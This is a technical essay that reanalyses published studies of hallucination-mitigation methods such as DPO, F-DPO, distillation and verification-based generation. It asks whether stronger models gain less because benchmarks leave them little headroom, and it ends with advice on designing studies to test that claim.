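SimpleQA, the original version of Epoch's question set, leaves the best systems little room to improve. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Developers reported all 44 listed scores themselves, and DeepSeek's model probably had web search, which makes the test measure lookup rather than memory. The average listed score is 37.8%, so the test can still show large gains for many models, particularly without search.

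TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is a poor choice for new mitigation studies. Its questions have been public since 2021, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. Its saturation index of 0.55 can't show how much room the top models have left to improve. Artificial Analysis lists dozens of current benchmarks, but neither TruthfulQA nor SimpleQA is among them.

FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay within a supplied document, had much more room. Google DeepMind (2025) released an updated version in December 2025 as one of four tests of factuality. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had the best average over the four and scored 69.0% (± 2.1 points) on Grounding, which left 31 points of headroom. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the current headroom is probably smaller. Some of it is also unrelated to hallucination, because an answer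 also fails if it doesn't do what the user asked.

How much room AA-Omniscience leaves for measuring improvement depends on which of its three scores a researcher uses. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize refusals, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The third score, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which for Fable is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

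Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so a method that teaches a model to admit ignorance has almost no room to improve it. The same method has a lot of room to improve Fable, the model with the best net score. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A model of that size can't know most of the answers, so it presumably keeps its rate low by declining to answer when it doesn't know.

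## Do smaller gains in stronger models come from the ceiling?

Three published studies each tested one mitigation method on models with different baselines, and in all three some of the stronger models gained less than the weaker ones. Limited headroom can explain most of these results, but the measurements are often too coarse to show that it was the cause.

### Preference training at four model sizes

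In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 to summarize news stories. The models range from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For DPO, they paired each reference summary with a corrupted copy, in which language models had replaced names and other details with false ones and added unsupported claims to at least one sentence. They also trained each model with SFT for comparison.

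Lakara and colleagues used GPT-4o as their detector, which split each summary into statements and checked them against the article. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that the article supports. They conclude that DPO makes small models much more faithful, with gains that shrink as models get larger.

| Parameters | Before training | After SFT | After DPO | Point gain from DPO | Relative reduction from DPO | Improvement in log-odds from DPO |
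|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 5 | 18% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 5 | 26% | 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2 | 22% | 0.27 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 20% | 0.23 |

The gains clearly shrink with model size when measured in points, but hardly at all on the other two scales. DPO cut the share of unsupported statements by 18% to 26% at every size, and the smallest cut was in the smallest model. The 7B model would have had to write flawless summaries to match the small models' five-point gain.

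The 7B model's real headroom was probably even smaller. Lakara and colleagues ran their detector on 651 summaries that human annotators had found free of hallucinations, and the average score was 0.97. If 0.97 is also the practical ceiling for the Qwen summaries, the 7B model closed one of its two points of headroom, or 50%, compared with 33% for the 3B model, 31% for the 1.5B model and 20% for the 0.5B model. That would reverse the conclusion, but the human-checked summaries came from other models, so the ceiling for Qwen could be somewhat higher or lower.

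All these percentages are imprecise because Lakara and colleagues round their scores to two decimal places. A reported rise from 0.95 to 0.96 could be a true rise of anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points, which puts the 7B model's relative reduction between 0% and 36%. The smallest model's baseline is also uncertain, since it is 0.72 in the main results but 0.74 in a fuller appendix table. With the appendix figure, DPO cut that model's unsupported statements by only 12%.

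Lakara and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on a different comparison, between DPO and SFT. DPO's advantage falls from four points at 0.5B to two at 1.5B and zero at 3B and 7B. Measuring the gains on a different scale would not change the zeros at 3B and 7B.

Even if DPO had an advantage over SFT in the larger models, the test might not have shown it. At 1.5B, 14% of statements were unsupported with DPO and 16% with SFT, a reduction of one-eighth. The same relative reduction would be 0.9 points at 3B and 0.5 points at 7B. Rounding could easily hide a 0.5-point difference. It would hide a 0.9-point difference only about one time in eight, but chance could also hide it, because both 3B scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, or one point.

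DPO's advantage in the small models is also uncertain. In the appendix, the SFT score at 0.5B is 0.75, which halves the advantage to two points, and the DPO score has a standard deviation of 0.04.

A score further from its maximum would be a better test of whether a ceiling causes the smaller gains, and *TrueBrief* reports two. One is GPT-4o's rating of how complete each summary was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and no model averaged above 3.8. DPO beat SFT on completeness by 0.12 at 0.5B and 0.05 at 1.5B, lost by 0.09 at 3B, and won by 0.01 at 7B. A ceiling can't explain that pattern, so it is some evidence that DPO's advantage really does shrink in larger models. The evidence is weak because every difference at the three smaller sizes is less than one standard deviation, and a complete summary isn't necessarily faithful.

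The other score with room to improve is the share of summaries in which fewer than 90% of the statements are supported. In a separate experiment with 100 articles, 76 summaries from the DPO-trained 0.5B model fell below 90%, as did 52 from the 1.5B model and 31 from the 3B model. A model can therefore support 93% of its statements and still fall below 90% on almost a third of its summaries. Lakara and colleagues don't report the same counts for SFT, which would have let them test their claim with far more headroom. They would also have needed more articles, since a one-eighth reduction would change only four or five of the 3B model's summaries.

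The ceiling is enough to explain why the larger models gained fewer points over their starting scores. It is still unclear whether DPO loses its advantage over SFT in larger models. The ceiling could make it look that way, and so could the tuning. Lakara and colleagues chose their mix of corrupted summaries by testing it on the 0.5B model and tuned DPO's main setting on the 1.5B model, so the recipe may suit small models better.

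By contrast, *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical question answering, concludes that its method works at least as well on a larger model as on a smaller one. After SFT, the 14B model scored 66.8 on a measure of how well its reasoning matched the evidence, which left plenty of room for improvement. Training that rewarded faithfulness raised its score to 85.1, while a 7B model with the same training reached 82.6. The conclusion is based on these final scores, but a model that starts higher will usually finish higher even if it gains less.

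### Distillation with little room and with more

The distillation study, *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, scored the same models on an easier and a harder dataset, which gives it an advantage over *TrueBrief*. The three student models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with a larger teacher from its own family. The students were trained on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, and not on the news articles used in the test.

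Each student's baseline is that same model after SFT on Dolly. Distillation kept the SFT objective and added the teacher's word probabilities as a second, weighted target.

CNN/Daily Mail was the easier dataset. XSUM, the harder one, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that heavily reword them. The table shows factual consistency scores from Vectara's open HHEM and gains from distillation at a weight of 1.0.

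| Student | CNN/Daily Mail baseline | Point gain | Relative reduction | XSUM baseline | Point gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86.3% | 1.1 | 8% | 73.8% | 1.4 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 0.3 | 5% | 79.2% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.2 | 3% | 76.0% | 1.6 | 7% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, distillation helped Llama-2 but did almost nothing for the newer models. On XSUM, where every model had more than 20 points of room to improve, the newer models gained slightly more than Llama-2. If the newer models were generally worse at learning from a teacher, they should have gained less than Llama-2 on both datasets.

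Llama-3.1 had 6.5 points of headroom on CNN/Daily Mail, easily enough to match Llama-2's gain of 1.1, so the ceiling didn't strictly block the newer models. But a high baseline shrinks gains well before it blocks them. With Llama-2's relative reduction of 8%, Llama-3.1 would have gained 0.5 points and Qwen 0.6. Headroom therefore accounts for between half and three-quarters of the newer models' shortfall, leaving 0.2 points unexplained for Llama-3.1 and 0.4 for Qwen.

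Chance could account for the rest, and perhaps for the whole pattern. The standard deviations on CNN/Daily Mail range from 0.2 to 1.2 points, but they measure variation across learning rates and batch sizes, not between identical training runs. If each average covers all six combinations of these settings that the researchers tried, and the six behave like independent runs, the newer models' shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.9 points would be only 1.2 and 1.1 standard errors.

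On XSUM, Llama-3.1's scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across settings after SFT, but only 0.1 after distillation. Distillation may therefore have mostly raised scores where the settings were badly chosen. A developer who tuned SFT carefully might have reached about 80.5% without a teacher, compared with 80.9% with one.

There is a further problem with comparing Llama-2 to the newer models, which is that it received a different treatment. Besides learning the teacher's word probabilities, it trained on answers that the teacher had written. The results at a weight of 0.1, the only other weight that all three models share, suggest that this mattered:

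| Student | Gain on CNN/Daily Mail at weight 0.1 | Gain on XSUM at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 |

At this weight, the newer models fall behind Llama-2 on XSUM too, even though they had plenty of room to improve. The teacher's written answers would explain this, because they stay in Llama-2's training data at any weight, while the newer models get almost nothing from the teacher when its probabilities barely count. Llama-2 may also respond to a lower weight than the newer models do. Either way, the newer models catch up only at the other weight.

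There may not have been much of a gain for the ceiling to compress. On the study's other hallucination measure, factual rate, distillation at a weight of 1.0 lowered the score in three of the six comparisons. Llama-3.1 fell from 80.7% to 78.0% on CNN/Daily Mail, although it had almost 20 points of room to improve on this measure.

One of the researchers' examples uses a BBC article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining the club Sale Sharks. After SFT, Qwen ignored the article and wrote a history of the club. After distillation, it kept to the article, mostly by copying sentences with small changes, but it added that Strauss had signed a two-year contract, a detail the article doesn't contain. The researchers call this a minor refinement, but by the usual standard of faithfulness it is a hallucination. The distilled summary is still far better than the SFT one, though copying can itself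 raise a detector's score.

This study therefore gives little reason to believe that newer models benefit less from distillation. They seemed to benefit less on CNN/Daily Mail, but limited headroom, noise and Llama-2's extra training data are all plausible explanations.

### An image model that gained less on every scale

The results of the third study, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), are harder to explain by headroom. The study used LLaVA models, which describe images and answer questions about them. These models hallucinate when, for example, they mention a dog that isn't in the picture. The study trained them with a variant of DPO on pairs of images and texts that differ in a small but important detail, starting with easy pairs and moving to harder ones.

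One test in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) was Object HalBench, in which models describe 300 images. The paper defines the main score as the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. In the detailed results, training cut this rate from 56.0% to 21.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 13.0% to 7.6% for the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B. The newer model gained less in points (5.3 against 34.6), in relative reduction (41% against 62%) and in log-odds (0.59 against 1.54). If the rates are exact, limited room below 100% consistency can't fully explain the newer model's smaller gain.

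The table with these figures contains an error. It gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a baseline of 56.0% hallucinated descriptions and 73.6% correct ones, but these should add up to 100%. The 73.6% is probably the mistake, because the 56.0% is close to other reported rates. Li and colleagues give a hallucination rate of 54.7% in their main results, and *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports 55.0% for the same model on the same benchmark.

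The main and detailed results differ slightly for every model, but both are consistent with the same counts of descriptions containing hallucinations. If LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 164 descriptions before training and 61 after, and LLaVA-1.6 in 36 before and 21 after, dividing by 300 gives the main results exactly. The same counts give the detailed results if each total excludes between 7 and 24 descriptions, perhaps because they mentioned no object that the checker could recognize.

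These counts provide little evidence about LLaVA-1.6. Its hallucinated descriptions fell from 36 to 21, and matching the older model's relative reduction would have required a fall to about 13, a difference of eight descriptions. If the runs before and after training are treated as independent, the 95% interval for LLaVA-1.6's relative reduction is 2% to 65%, which includes the older model's 63% on the same counts. In log-odds, however, the gap between the two models is about 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Whether the data show that the newer model benefited less therefore depends on the scale used.

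Checker errors could also have produced the gap. Object HalBench finds objects in a description by exact word matching, so it may flag a real object that is missing from its list for the image. By the earlier formula for observed rates, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would make the true relative reductions equal, at 69% for both models. That rate is possible because it is below LLaVA-1.6's final observed rate of 7.0%, and it would mean that about 14 of the 21 descriptions the checker still flagged were false alarms. Someone could check this in an afternoon by looking at the 21 images.

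Li and colleagues also tested on AMBER, which has 1,004 images to describe, and MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 as the judge.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucination rate | Relative reduction | Log-odds improvement | LLaVA-1.6-7B hallucination rate | Relative reduction | Log-odds improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 54.7% to 20.3% | 63% | 1.55 | 12.0% to 7.0% | 42% | 0.59 |
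| AMBER | 40.4% to 19.5% | 52% | 1.03 | 49.7% to 27.1% | 45% | 0.98 |
| MMHal-Bench | 59% to 44% | 25% | 0.61 | 43% to 32% | 26% | 0.47 |

On AMBER, LLaVA-1.6 has a weaker baseline than LLaVA-1.5, and it gained slightly more points and almost as much in log-odds. On MMHal-Bench it again has the stronger baseline and gained fewer points (11 against 15), but its relative reduction was the same. Its gain was far smaller than LLaVA-1.5's only on the test where it had the least room to improve, so a floor in that test is a more likely explanation than a general resistance to the training.

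*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) examined six other methods on three image models and found that lower hallucination scores often came with less informative answers. That doesn't seem to have happened here. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 53.6% of an image's objects after training, up from 50.1%, and LLaVA-1.6's share barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.2%.

Li and colleagues' results for a larger model help separate the effect of model size from that of headroom. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 49.3% to 23.3% on Object HalBench, having started with almost as much room to improve as the 7B version. Its relative reduction was 53%, compared with 63% for the 7B model, and a ceiling can't explain that difference. However, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and it did not appear with another method. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*,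 the 7B model went from 55.0% to 12.3% and the 13B model from 52.0% to 11.3%, a relative reduction of 78% for both.

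## What besides the baseline decides how much a model gains?

If two models start at the same hallucination rate and a mitigation method helps one far more than the other, the baseline can't explain the difference. One study of seven models includes such a pair.

### Two models that start at 7.2%

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a weakness in the data that DPO learns from. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one, so the preferred answer in a training pair may be hallucinated. Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If only the preferred answer is hallucinated, F-DPO swaps the two, a step called label flipping.

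F-DPO also adds a margin to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(β × (m − λΔ))

Here m is how much training has strengthened the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant. Δ is 1 if only the rejected answer hallucinates, and 0 otherwise. When Δ is 0, the formula is ordinary DPO. When Δ is 1 and λ is 100, as in the main experiments, the loss stays high long after it would have become negligible under ordinary DPO.

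GPT-4o-mini labeled the training answers and also graded the test answers from 0 to 10. The researchers counted any grade below 5 as a hallucination.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO | Relative reduction from F-DPO | Log-odds improvement from F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 89% | 2.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 80% | 2.08 |
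| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 55% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 31% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 6% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | −18% | −0.19 |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2 points, which points to a test of 500 prompts. A test of 250 would give multiples of 0.4, which 18.2% and 30.2% are not, and a test of 1,000 would almost certainly have produced some odd tenths. (Chaduvula and colleagues give the figure of 500 only for a separate test, TruthfulQA.)

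Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B both started with 36 hallucinations on 500 prompts, but Qwen fell to four and Gemma only to 34. Their log-odds improvements differ by 2.20. If the samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of one divided by each count of hallucinated and sound answers, before and after, for both models. This is 0.59, so the difference is almost four standard errors. Luck in training is also unlikely to explain it, because three F-DPO training runs of Llama-3.2-1B gave an average hallucination rate of 29.2% with a standard error of only 0.4 points.

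So the two models responded very differently to the same training, at least as GPT-4o-mini graded them, but they may not have had equal headroom. By the earlier argument about false alarms, the judge's false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.8% on the trained Qwen's outputs, but as high as 6.8% on the trained Gemma's. All 34 of Gemma's remaining flags could in principle be mistakes by the judge. Two other variants of the training left Gemma at 6.4% and 6.2%, which is a little suspicious, as if something stopped the rate from falling below 6%. Someone would have to read the 34 answers to find out whether the flags are mistakes.

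The grades also measure more than factual accuracy. In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. A model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer a factuality grade of 1 for promoting something illegal. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. If Qwen complied with such requests more often than Gemma before training, some of Qwen's 32 fixed "hallucinations" may be new refusals. Removing the harmful prompts from the test would check this guess.

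Using one judge for both jobs raises another doubt, like the one about the insurance model trained on HHEM's scores. F-DPO may train a model to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, and some models may learn this faster than others. The researchers compared the judge with human annotators on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good agreement overall but doesn't show that the judge was equally accurate on Qwen's and Gemma's answers.

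The same judge also graded the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, and there Gemma-2-9B improved more than Qwen2.5-14B, the reverse of the earlier result. Gemma's failure rate fell from 2.3% to 1.1%, while Qwen's went from 0.9% to 0.8%. Qwen had only about seven failures to fix, so AlpacaEval could hardly have shown a gain from F-DPO. Since Qwen had shown an 89% reduction on another test, its small change here looks like a ceiling effect.

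Qwen3-8B had the largest point gain of any model on the main test but got worse on AlpacaEval, going from 1.7% to 3.0%. That rise is only about 1.7 standard errors, but it fits a wider pattern. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of preference training for factuality and found little or no improvement outside the domain of the training data.

### Do larger models gain more from F-DPO?

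Chaduvula and colleagues write that larger models gain more from the margin because they have more stored knowledge for the method to draw out. The seven results support this only weakly. The rank correlation between model size and log-odds improvement is about 0.5, and with seven models it would need to be about 0.79 to be significant. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B are nearly the same size, but their log-odds improved by 2.08 and 0.65.

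Model family predicts the improvement much better. All three Qwen models improved more than both Llama models, which improved more than both Gemma models. If family made no difference, seven models would separate this cleanly by family only about 3% of the time. Nobody predicted the pattern in advance, however, so that figure overstates the evidence for it. Within each family, larger models gained more, but the two Llama models differ by less than one standard error, as do the two Gemma models.

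The project page for *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports the effects of label flipping and the margin separately. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 3.6% with standard DPO on flipped labels, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 6.4%, 8.8%, and 6.8%. Adding the margin to flipped labels therefore did almost nothing for Gemma, although a model with 9 billion parameters should have plenty of knowledge to draw out.

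A model's family combines many things, including its training data and how its developer tuned it before release, so it doesn't explain why a model gains more or less. When a strong model gains little, several explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that a ceiling effect doesn't.

### The remaining errors may be harder to fix

A strong model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so a method that removes them has little left to fix. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 9,448 tasks that separate four kinds of failure. Its definition of hallucination is unusually broad and includes bad reasoning and failure to follow instructions. The table compares the model that scored best overall with a small open model.

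| Kind of failure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4.5 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 25.5% | 13.8% | 46% |
| Missing knowledge | 14.0% | 6.4% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 54.5% | 19.7% | 64% |
| Following instructions | 23.4% | 15.8% | 32% |

Reasoning is the largest problem for both the small model and the strong one, so its rank alone is weak evidence that the hard errors are the ones that remain. Reasoning is also where the strong model has improved most, while instruction errors have persisted.

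The models do differ in their mix of failures. Suppose a method halves reasoning errors and changes nothing else. The average failure rate over the four kinds would fall by 23% for Llama and by 18% for Claude. Llama would benefit more even though the method works equally well on both models' reasoning errors.

Side effects can widen the gap between what weak and strong models gain. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to math problems, and its failure rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. But its rate for wrong knowledge rose from 43.2% to 67.0%, and its rate for not following instructions rose from 35.3% to 61.9%. A model that already makes few reasoning errors would gain little from such training and could lose a lot. Putting more examples in the prompt changed no rate by more than 1.4 points. These results come from one small model, so they show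 that the trade-off exists, but not that strong models fare worse.

Researchers can test whether harder errors explain the strong model's smaller gain by sorting the baseline's failures by kind and difficulty, then comparing a weak and a strong model within each group. If harder errors are the reason, the two models should gain about equally within each group. The strong model's overall gain would also stay small on a much larger test with the same mix of errors. A harder test would restore the gain only if it made the strong model again produce errors that the method can fix.

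### The training examples may not suit the model

A model gains little from DPO if it can already distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) varied the contrast between the two answers. They trained models to summarize texts and describe tables, and generated each rejected answer from a blend of two models. Most of its words came from a fine-tuned model that was given the source. The rest came from the original model, which continued the text plausibly without the source.

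Training worked best when 40% to 60% of the words in the rejected answers came from the original model. When few did, the rejected answers were too close to the good ones, and training lowered the probability of both until the model began to repeat itself. When most did, the rejected answers barely related to the source, and the trained model was about as faithful as one with ordinary fine-tuning.

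On ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables, Llama-2-7B scored 46.4 out of 100 for faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning. Four older methods, some designed for much smaller models, changed that score by at most 0.3 points, while SCOPE raised it to 51.9. A ceiling therefore doesn't explain why the older methods had so little effect. Duong and colleagues suspect that these methods work less well on recent models because these models are larger and designed differently, but they ran no small models, so this explanation is conjecture.

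A fixed set of bad examples could therefore challenge a weak model but be trivial for a strong one. This might have happened in *TrueBrief*, where the researchers chose their mix of corrupted summaries using the smallest model. If so, generating new rejected answers from the larger model should increase its gain on the same test, whereas new examples shouldn't help if a ceiling is limiting the gain.

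The preferred answers can also cause problems, because a strong model may already write better ones. The results for ordinary DPO in the F-DPO study fit this explanation. The two models with initial hallucination rates above 40% improved, while the five with lower rates all got worse. Together, those five went from 341 hallucinations in 2,500 answers to 421, a rise of about three standard errors. Regression to the mean would have a similar effect, but it is far too weak to explain Qwen3-8B's fall of 12 points. A ceiling can't explain the losses either, since it can only shrink a gain. Chaduvula and colleagues blame preference data that reward confident errors, which would be consistent with preferred answers that are better than a weak model's but worse than a strong model's.

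### Fine-tuning can add hallucinations

Preferred answers may also contain facts the model never learned. *FLAME Factuality Aware Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that training on unfamiliar knowledge encourages hallucination, and that answers written by people often contain such knowledge. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by drawing 181,000 Chinese questions from an online encyclopedia that most models were probably trained on.

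In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. In a control run with only familiar facts, accuracy stayed high and finished at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

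The damage was worst when new names resembled names the model already knew. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points with 10,000 invented place names of this kind, but by only 2.1 points when random codes replaced the names.

A method might fix half of a model's hallucinated answers but spoil 2% of its correct ones. Such damage matters most for strong models, because they have more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

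| Baseline rate | Fixed per 1,000 answers | Spoiled per 1,000 answers | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 14 | 16.4% |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 2% | 10 | 19.6 | 3.0% |

The method helps any model with a baseline above about 3.8% and harms any model below it. In practice, a strong model may lose a smaller share of its sound answers. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, a model is less likely to forget a fact when it is more confident of that fact or has more dimensions in which to store it. They saw the same trends in models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but didn't test whether strong models are more fragile.

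Comparing verdicts article by article can distinguish this explanation from a ceiling effect. Near a ceiling, a good method produces a few fixes and almost no new failures. If fine-tuning does damage, the same small net gain will come from more fixes and more new failures. In that case, removing unfamiliar facts from the training data should also reduce the share of sound answers that the method spoils.

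### The teacher may have little to add

A strong student might gain little from distillation because its teacher is hardly any better. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they also tried a teacher that was no better than the student. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the familiar facts, then penalized the model for drifting from that copy's word probabilities while it learned the new facts.

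The copy couldn't teach the model any facts it lacked. Even so, the distilled model kept 91% accuracy on known facts, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, and learned almost as many new ones. Distillation also helped with more realistic training data. After training on 15,000 general instructions and answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B had 85.2% accuracy on known facts with the copy as teacher, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

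In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, part of any advantage that distillation has over SFT may come from limiting the damage that SFT does, which doesn't require a stronger teacher. A control in which each student learns from a copy of itself would show how much the larger teacher adds.

If a weak teacher is limiting a strong student, a better teacher should raise the student's score on the same test, whereas changing the teacher should not affect the score if the ceiling is responsible. A weak teacher would also limit the gain on tests with plenty of room for improvement, where a ceiling effect should fade.

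### Earlier training may have done the work already

Developers usually tune a model for accuracy before they release it, and a second round of similar training may add little. The F-DPO study included a small experiment on diminishing returns that trained Qwen2.5-14B on different amounts of the 45,000 pairs.

| Share of the training pairs | Hallucination rate | Average factuality grade (out of 10) |
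|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 7.80 |
| 25% | 5.0% | 8.40 |
| 50% | 1.2% | 8.73 |
| 100% | 1.2% | 8.86 |

If a model had already trained on half of these pairs, training on the other half would not change its hallucination rate. That could be a ceiling effect, since only six failures were left to fix. Gains in the average grade also shrink, even though the average is still more than a point below 10. This could also be a ceiling effect, because the highest average Chaduvula and colleagues report for any model is 8.96. GPT-4o-mini may rarely give higher grades, so the practical ceiling may be around 9.

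A strong model may gain little from preference pairs because its earlier training already provided their benefit, or because the test has no room left for improvement. Applying a different kind of mitigation, such as letting the model look things up, can help show which explanation is right. It could still raise the score on the same test in the first case, but not in the second. Trying the original method on a version of the model from before its developer tuned it wouldn't separate the two explanations. The method would probably help that version more, but its baseline would also be lower, so either explanation could account for the larger gain.

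### When the stronger model gains more

Some methods work only with a capable model. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces EWE, a system that interrupts a model as it writes, retrieves relevant passages, and has a separate fact-checker examine the new sentences. When the checker finds a false claim, EWE deletes the sentence, puts the correction in a working memory that the model consults, and has the model write the sentence again.

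Chen and colleagues tested EWE on the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They scored answers with VeriScore, which combines the share of an answer's claims that web searches support with a measure of whether the answer makes enough supported claims. The table also shows how much of each gain goes beyond ordinary retrieval, in which the model receives ten relevant passages before it starts.

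| Test | 70B baseline | Gain from EWE | Gain beyond retrieval | 8B baseline | Gain from EWE | Gain beyond retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 63.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 51.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 65.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 28.9 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

On LongFact and Fava, the two models started almost level, but the larger one gained about three or four times as much, so the difference can't be due to their baselines. The 8B model gained slightly more on Biography, but it started 8 points lower, and nearly all of its gain came from retrieval. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model is worse at using feedback and doesn't always produce a correct sentence on the second attempt.

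While writing, EWE gets feedback from a fact-checker that uses the same models that compute its VeriScore. In a small check with human annotators, VeriScore agreed with people about as well on EWE's sentences as on those from ordinary retrieval, which is reassuring, but the larger model might still be better at writing text that this checker accepts. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for the scores, and Fava has only 141 prompts, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

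Chain-of-verification, in which the model checks and revises its own draft without outside sources, relies even more on the model's own judgment and produced a wider gap between the two models. On LongFact, it lowered the 70B model's score by 0.5 points and the 8B model's by 19. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's low scores to shorter answers, which make fewer claims, so the 8B model's drop doesn't necessarily mean it wrote more falsehoods.

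Size seems to matter much less when a method trains each model on examples suited to it. SCOPE builds its rejected answers from the model it trains, and Duong and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The two models started within 1 point of each other on all seven datasets. The smaller model gained 5.5 points on average and the larger one 5.1. Their gains differed by less than 1 point on four of the datasets. The largest difference was on E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, where the 7B model gained 2.0 points and the 13B model lost 1.8.

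F-DPO also trained its models, but it used the same pairs for every model, and its results varied far more between them. That contrast fits the idea that unsuitable examples cause unequal gains, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Chen and colleagues' explanation for EWE would be easier to test. Researchers could give both Llama models the same false sentences with the same corrections and count how often each model's rewrite is true.

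## What evidence would show that a method helps strong models less?

To show that a method helps strong models less, researchers have to estimate the difference between its gain on strong models and its gain on weaker ones. Suppose they want to test this for a method that fine-tunes models to write more faithful summaries.

### Designing the study

Researchers should start by writing down the claim, including the scale and the smallest difference that would matter. For example, they might claim that the method's reduction in the log-odds of hallucination is at least 0.4 smaller in models with a baseline hallucination rate below 5% than in models with a rate above 20%. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose the scale after seeing the results, and strong models will nearly always gain less in percentage points.

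Comparing one weak model with one strong model is not enough, because any two models differ in more than strength. In the F-DPO study, the seven models' log-odds improvements had a standard deviation of 0.94. If models usually vary that much, researchers would need about 30 weak and 30 strong ones for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7, which is the difference they would see if a method halved the odds of hallucination in weak models and did nothing for strong ones. Within a model family, the standard deviation was only about 0.5, so a study with one weak and one strong model from each family would need about 11 families. These figures are very rough because they come from seven models, but adding more articles clearly can't make up for having too few models. Researchers should sort models into weak and strong using scores from a separate run on different articles, to avoid regression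 to the mean.

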